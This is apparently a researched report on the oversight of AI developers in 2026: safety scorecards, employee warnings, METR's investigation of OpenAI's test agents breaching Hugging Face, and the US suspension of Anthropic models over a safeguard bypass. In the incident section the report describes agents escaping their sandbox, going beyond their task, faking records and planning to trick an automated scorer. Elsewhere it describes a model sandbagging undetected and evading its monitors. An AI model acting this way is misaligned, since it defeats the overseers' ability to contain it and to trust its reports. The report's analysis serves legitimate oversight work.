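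The record suggests that developers carry out their frameworks' procedures, such as testing models and publishing results, but that their promises to stop are much less dependable. Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI classed its own product as Critical and delayed parts of its development and release. Even then, the launch came less than four weeks after the first warning.

### What outside scorecards measure

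Few people have time to read every framework and system card, so several organisations review them and publish grades. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs trials of how much its models help people do harm, whether outsiders test its models before release, and whether its framework has measurable thresholds. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged these into six domain grades and an overall grade.

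| Company | Overall score and grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
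| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies scored best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They advised OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent.

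The grades mostly measure what companies disclose. The institute admits it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmark results, and one is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company that described its tests well but ran them badly might score well. A low grade is therefore better evidence of poor safety than a high grade is of good safety, because a company with good evidence of safety usually has reason to publish it.

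Small differences between the companies' scores mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.30 would have been enough for a C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The graders are also not neutral on policy. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel publicly criticised OpenAI in both the Codex and the Hugging Face disputes. This does not make the grades wrong, but the index and those criticisms are not fully independent evidence.

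Other scorecards deal only with disclosure. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which first appeared in October 2023, grades developers on how open they are about their models. In August 2026, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* counted what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies disclosed on nine AI issues, such as board oversight and preventing harm. Nearly half disclosed nothing on any of them. Salesforce, a business software company, was the only one to cover all nine, ahead of both OpenAI and Anthropic, though disclosing more does not show that a company knows more about keeping powerful AI under control.

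### What employees know

Employees see things that no scorecard covers. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its staff heavily used "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release, for coding and other work (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Employees may also know whether a safety team had enough time for its tests or whether managers ignored its advice.

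Employees can only serve as a check if they can speak without losing their careers. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to report a suspected violation and to ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, but OpenAI investigates such reports itself. The Safety Index's three whistleblowing indicators cover whether a company's policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff feel able to speak. Meta's case shows why the third is needed. Its written policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the person who signs it to criticise the company.

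Some insiders have voiced safety concerns publicly. PBS reported that an Anthropic researcher named Coxon resigned and wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an insider who believed that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

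*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills had more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

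These responses are compatible with what the employees said. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it can't show what share of the two workforces has these doubts, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge whether they worked on safety or had only heard colleagues talk about it. Colleagues' opinions also aren't fully independent of one another. But the sources have seen the models, and they have little obvious reason to harm companies that pay them and are about to sell shares. Their doubts seem to justify an outside inspection, but not any particular estimate of the danger.

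### Candour or marketing

AI companies also warn that their own products could be dangerous, which is unusual in business. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports critics' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as the dominant firms. The reporters disagreed. They had talked with dozens of insiders over several months, found them increasingly frightened, and thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen the unreleased models.

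The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings supports their critics. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that within a fortnight, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulators could manage, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially for stock-market listings. Some warnings would also hurt rivals more than the company issuing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw them later. He may well be right, but Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from tighter rules on open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) lists David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who see a risk of regulatory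 capture.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted its most advanced cyber abilities at launch and added monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for that monitoring at about 20%. These steps suggest that OpenAI's warning was not only meant to get attention, since the company could have issued it without the expense. But caution can also be good for business. In Just Capital's August survey, 55% of American adults said that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models.

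The content of a warning is more revealing than its tone. When OpenAI says that Astra can break into well-protected systems, it warns the public but also tells customers that the product is very capable. Some findings in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are much harder to read as advertising, because customers are not going to pay more for a model that its maker has more trouble supervising. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

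A company's admission that its monitoring has become less reliable is probably stronger evidence of candour than an announcement that its model is dangerously capable. In an example with invented percentages, a reader starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be candid or merely marketing. If 90% of candid companies and 80% of marketing ones would make the announcement, it raises the probability of candour only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%. If 60% of candid companies but only 10% of marketing ones would make the admission, it raises the probability to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%.

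However, a frightened researcher can give a sincere warning and still be wrong. Outsiders can test the model to settle whether it is as capable as the company claims, whatever the company's motives.

A company's motive for making safety commitments would be easier to establish if it accepted rules that burden it as much as its rivals and sometimes acted before they did, as a candid company would. So far the evidence on this is poor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but according to the Future of Life Institute, every such endorsement depends on other companies in several countries stopping at the same time, and no company has promised to go first.

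The companies' share prospectuses could also be informative, because securities law punishes firms that mislead investors. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk, so investors would learn little from a general statement that AI may be dangerous. A specific account of which safeguards had failed, and how much a delay would cost, would be much better evidence of candour.

Internal records would be the best evidence, because if staff told executives the same things that executives told the public, the warnings were at least sincere. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting researchers from four outside organisations work inside the company, under rules that provide for discussions with employees and for publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These researchers could compare the public warnings with the private ones, but they could not make OpenAI act on what they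 found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the faults that testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

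## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers read records of what the models had done. The researchers corrected part of OpenAI's account, but they could investigate only the questions and dates that OpenAI had agreed to.

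### What happened, and what OpenAI said first

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, with each copy using software tools to go through its problem step by step. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but from 8 July they did both. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they took credentials and copied some private data and code.

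Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

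On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. It also said its own security team had discovered the activity. A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July because the company was still investigating.

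OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, in a 37-page technical report. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May, and late that month one of its teams noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

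OpenAI admitted that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its July statement that it had discovered the activity internally was true of the alert on 19 July. But its readers would not have known that staff had linked suspicious activity to the same evaluation more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI itself may not have realized this by 21 July, since the leaders handling the July outage had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

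### How METR came to investigate

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July it urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to subject the most serious to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

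METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions the investigators were to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The other six closely resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations before the two organisations agreed on terms.

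Several of METR's other questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network.

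Within those limits, OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access. It shared more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

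OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained over a hundred, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on several drafts. METR stated on the front page that, apart from redactions METR had pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement is useful because METR could have withheld it if OpenAI had cut something important, but readers still depend on METR's judgment of what was important.

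### What METR confirmed and corrected

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. The investigators' scans found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found no agent that alerted one.

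METR's main correction concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI and most news reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any of the problems. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

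The agents wanted to falsify the evidence of what they had done, which makes the incident more worrying for anyone who relies on evaluations. In at least 96 of the transcripts, they successfully faked the records of some of their actions. All the fakes METR found were small trials, apparently aimed at the scorer rather than at people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that most agents already had the right answer, but still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack.

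METR had less to say about other parts of OpenAI's account.

| OpenAI's account | What METR could establish |
|---|---|
| The models broke in to get test solutions | Corrected: they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked |
| The research prototype did most of it and GPT-5.6 Sol took part | Confirmed: about 95% and 5% of the agents involved |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July | Supported by the transcripts and by Hugging Face |
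| OpenAI never meant to release the prototype | Not tested: METR repeated OpenAI's statement |
| Nothing critical to the incident is missing from 26 June to 6 July | Not tested: METR saw one transcript from those days |
| Staff missed early signals, and OpenAI has since improved its monitoring | Outside the agreed scope |

The last row matters most for the public because it covers OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI investigated that conduct itself, while METR investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

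On the seventh question, METR agreed that the test had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible problems searched widely for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, the 198 of 898 problems (22%) that its models had never solved accounted for 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the specific prompt it gave the agents. METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, so they had not misunderstood an unclear rule.

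### Whether the access produced evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that outside evaluators' access to AI companies yields useful results. METR's investigation is a good test of the distinction between access and evidence, because METR's access grew in stages and its conclusions changed each time.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts for the visit, and then about 200 more at the investigators' request, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not tell whether these were typical. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and put the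 share at roughly 30%.

OpenAI had earlier decided against collecting a broader set of transcripts because it would take too long. After seeing these results, it provided about 1,200, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. With these, METR could trace 99 of 100 random messages to a likely author. It also learned for the first time that agents had successfully faked records. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, METR would have missed one of its most important findings, despite having free access to an office, interviews and hundreds of internal documents.

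Even the final set of transcripts was hard to turn into evidence. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no case of the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

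This affects METR's negative findings much more than its positive ones. A human can confirm that a faked record is fake by looking at it. But when a scan finds little sign of agents trying to deceive people, the value of that result depends on how many real cases the scan would have caught. Suppose, for illustration, that there were four real cases. A scan with an 80% chance of catching each one would almost never miss all four, while a scan with a 20% chance would miss all four 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. METR knew that its scan for faked records had missed some, and it warned that it could not rule out stronger examples of deception.

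Some of the best evidence came from Hugging Face, which had its own logs. According to Fortune (2026), it published a 23-page account on 29 July, when OpenAI had offered only a blog post and a seven-point update. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Its account is not wholly independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, but OpenAI did not choose what went into the logs.

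Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, so Holz goes slightly too far in *Who checks what AI can do?* in writing that nobody outside the AI companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened in this and similar incidents. But Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems, not the agents' reasoning or the weeks of warning signs at OpenAI.

Ordinary outside testing would not have helped much either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, the same day agents inside OpenAI first gained administrator control of the shared server. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees.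 Apollo is an evaluator that wants this kind of work, but its argument is sound, because nobody would have sent the prototype behind most of the attack for a pre-release test when it was never going to be released.

### The challenge to METR's independence

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

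A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The reply about timing is partly convincing, since no investigator had a spouse on the board while the work was under way. But it leaves open whether discussions about the seat had begun by then, which an investigator would normally declare. METR's findings don't look like a favour to OpenAI, though, because METR contradicted the company's account of the motive and published a long list of what OpenAI had kept out of scope.

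METR accepted no fee for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These were hardly a profit, since METR spent them on analysing OpenAI's data. But METR has other ties to AI developers. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and computing for its evaluations and research, and it says it has helped companies develop their safety policies (METR, 2025). An evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill can lose the access and computing it needs for its work. Critics of the current system, writing for Torchbearer Community, make this argument about evaluators in general, which depend on companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms.

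The strongest support for that argument comes from a footnote in METR's report. The investigators wrote that they were aware a tough report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure was honest, and it is more informative than the marriage because it describes an actual influence on the text, though readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

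The two suspicions about METR also imply opposite biases. Ties to AI companies might lead an evaluator to play down a danger, and ties to effective altruism might lead it to exaggerate one. METR reported both alarming findings, such as the faked records, and a reassuring one, that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is some evidence against a consistent slant, though opposing biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

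The pool of competent people is probably small. Excluding everyone with a friend, spouse or former employer in the industry would leave few who could make sense of these transcripts. Even this team concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts for some of the technical details of the break-in. The shortage of experts is a reason to tolerate some conflicts of interest, but also to disclose them in the report itself and to let a second team, with different ties, analyse the same records. METR worked without binding conflict-of-interest rules like those the FRONTIER Act proposes for licensed auditors.

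### Reporting incidents voluntarily

In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published a framework for reporting such cases to the public, with third-party auditors for the more complex ones. Curi reported that the framework is voluntary. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but objected that "it's only based on their goodwill".

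*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that summer that their systems had hacked third parties during testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own in July. This suggests that organizations currently disclose a fair amount out of goodwill, but it can't show how many incidents went unreported.

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to volunteer bad news. By the time OpenAI came forward, the victim had already announced the attack and had OpenAI's server name in its records, so staying silent would have been risky. OpenAI's disclosure of the six incidents in September is better evidence, if outsiders would not otherwise have learned of them. OpenAI also deserves credit for inviting investigators, and for inviting them back when they complained that their data was incomplete.

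Companies may not keep reporting incidents out of goodwill, though. A company is most likely to report an incident when it is embarrassing but harmless, or when rivals are reporting theirs, and least likely when a report would delay an important release or invite a lawsuit. The developers similarly kept their promises to pause only until those promises became burdensome, and then weakened them. Outside testing also depends on companies choosing to cooperate, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out.

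A legal duty to report would remove the company's choice about whether to disclose, but it would not have revealed the message board in May. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it, but the people responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand what it meant. An outsider would need to be inside the company before anything went wrong to catch that kind of failure, with the right to look at alerts that staff had dismissed. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack and could not require OpenAI to change anything.

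## The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Unlike METR, the US Commerce Department can restrict the use of a model. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide for almost three weeks. The department published neither its order nor the evidence behind it, so outsiders had to rely mostly on what the government and the company said.

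### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called it "safe for general use" because separate AI systems, called classifiers, looked for dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past all the classifiers would in effect have had Mythos 5.

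Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about an unrelated topic. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every other frontier model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

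On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including its own employees and people inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

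On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

### Two claims that could both be true

The government made its case mostly through unnamed officials and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. CyberScoop reported that officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too.

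Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

| | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way past the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model | A narrow bypass that reached only routine defensive work |
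| Why it matters, or doesn't | Adversaries could use it for cyberattacks | Weaker public models can do the same things |
| What would be safe enough | No public standard; some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass | No known universal jailbreak, and monitoring to catch the rest |
| Evidence offered | A spoken description to Anthropic | Summaries of its own and outsiders' tests |

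The two sides disagreed about how much protection a model like Fable needs. Their claims about jailbreaks barely contradict each other, because a model can have no known universal jailbreak and still have several narrow ones, and the government did not say publicly that Amazon's was universal.

Anthropic's claim was also weaker than it sounded. At launch, the company had admitted that the UK institute "has made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in brief testing, but it left this out of its statement three days later. In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Uren (2026) writes that the institute tested for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Those hours came from a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Uren's newsletter readers would have thought the British government's testers had vouched for the safeguards, when they had come closer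 to breaking them than any other testers Anthropic mentioned.

Amazon's findings, however, seem to have been modest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same work to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

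More than 40 security specialists made a similar argument in an open letter, reported in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who led the group, said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux operating system and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise.

The comparison with other models shows that Amazon's demonstration was fairly harmless, but not that the bypass itself was, because known and planted flaws can be easy enough for even a weak model to find. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This is the government's best reply to the open letter, since bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards gives a user at most GPT-5.5's capabilities, while a similar bypass of Fable's might give them much more.

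To settle this, someone could have tried the bypass on hard problems that Mythos 5 can solve and other public models mostly can't. Suppose that Mythos 5 solves *M* of 100 such problems, the best other public model solves *W*, and Fable with the bypass solves *F*. The share of Mythos's extra ability that the bypass unlocks is then

(*F* − *W*) / (*M* − *W*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is 60 and *W* is 10. An *F* of 12 would mean the bypass unlocked 2/50, or 4%, and Anthropic would be largely right. An *F* of 45 would mean it unlocked 35/50, or 70%, and the government would have had good reason to act. The testers could have published this score without revealing the technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor the government published a test of this kind.

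Nobody had set a limit to compare a score with. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Many specialists think no developer can currently build these. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But its own test of safety, the absence of a universal jailbreak, is too lenient by itself, because a model would pass it despite a jailbreak that worked only for attacks on one kind of banking software.

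Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily people can find the technique. This is a clear improvement on arguing about the word "jailbreak", but the version Anthropic described in June did not say how to weigh the four ratings or what score should lead to a model's withdrawal. The first rating would also fall as rivals release stronger models, so a dangerous jailbreak could score low because other companies' models were just as dangerous.

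### Who assessed the evidence

Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* names others who joined calls with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler and several White House aides. None of those named worked for the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

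Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter.

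Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, by contrast, found that the centre was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came from a contest among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

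Both accounts could be accurate if CAISI had assessed the model but senior officials decided on other grounds. The timing suggests that the officials did. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and a source close to the company said that officials had not objected. Anthropic says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable. If CAISI's tests had found an unacceptable danger, officials should have raised it before 9 June. The new information known to have reached officials between the release and the order came from companies. It reached the treasury secretary, who does not oversee AI testing, before it reached any testers the government has mentioned.

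The official quoted by Axios says the government ran its own tests once it was clear the problem needed attention. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any tests in that time must have been quick, and nobody has published them.

Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as a threat to national security. This is possible, because strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. But the account comes from Anthropic, the company CAISI was assessing. According to Transformer, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month, so readers could not check Anthropic's account against CAISI's own words.

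The government had the expertise, access and authority to oversee Anthropic, but different offices held them, and nothing required Lutnick to wait for the people who had tested the model. Lutnick was also independent of Anthropic, but an independent overseer can still be biased against a company.

Specialists had more influence on how the suspension ended. While Lutnick negotiated with allies at the G7 summit in France, Fall held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic sent engineers, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency told them the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic had to make more.

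### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says Fable now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Blocking 99% of attempts is impressive if each attempt takes substantial effort or gets the attacker banned, but much less so if attackers can easily keep trying. Someone who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it monitors for repeated misuse. The figure also covers only the technique Amazon had already found, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

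Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use it, and he did not mention Fable. This makes sense if the safeguard was the list of approved users. But Wingrove and Metz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

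Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply computing power for government tests and assign staff to joint research. These commitments may do more for safety than the classifier, since they could let government testers see a problem like Amazon's before release. They also make it hard to tell what satisfied the government. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This could refer to the classifier, the promises or both.

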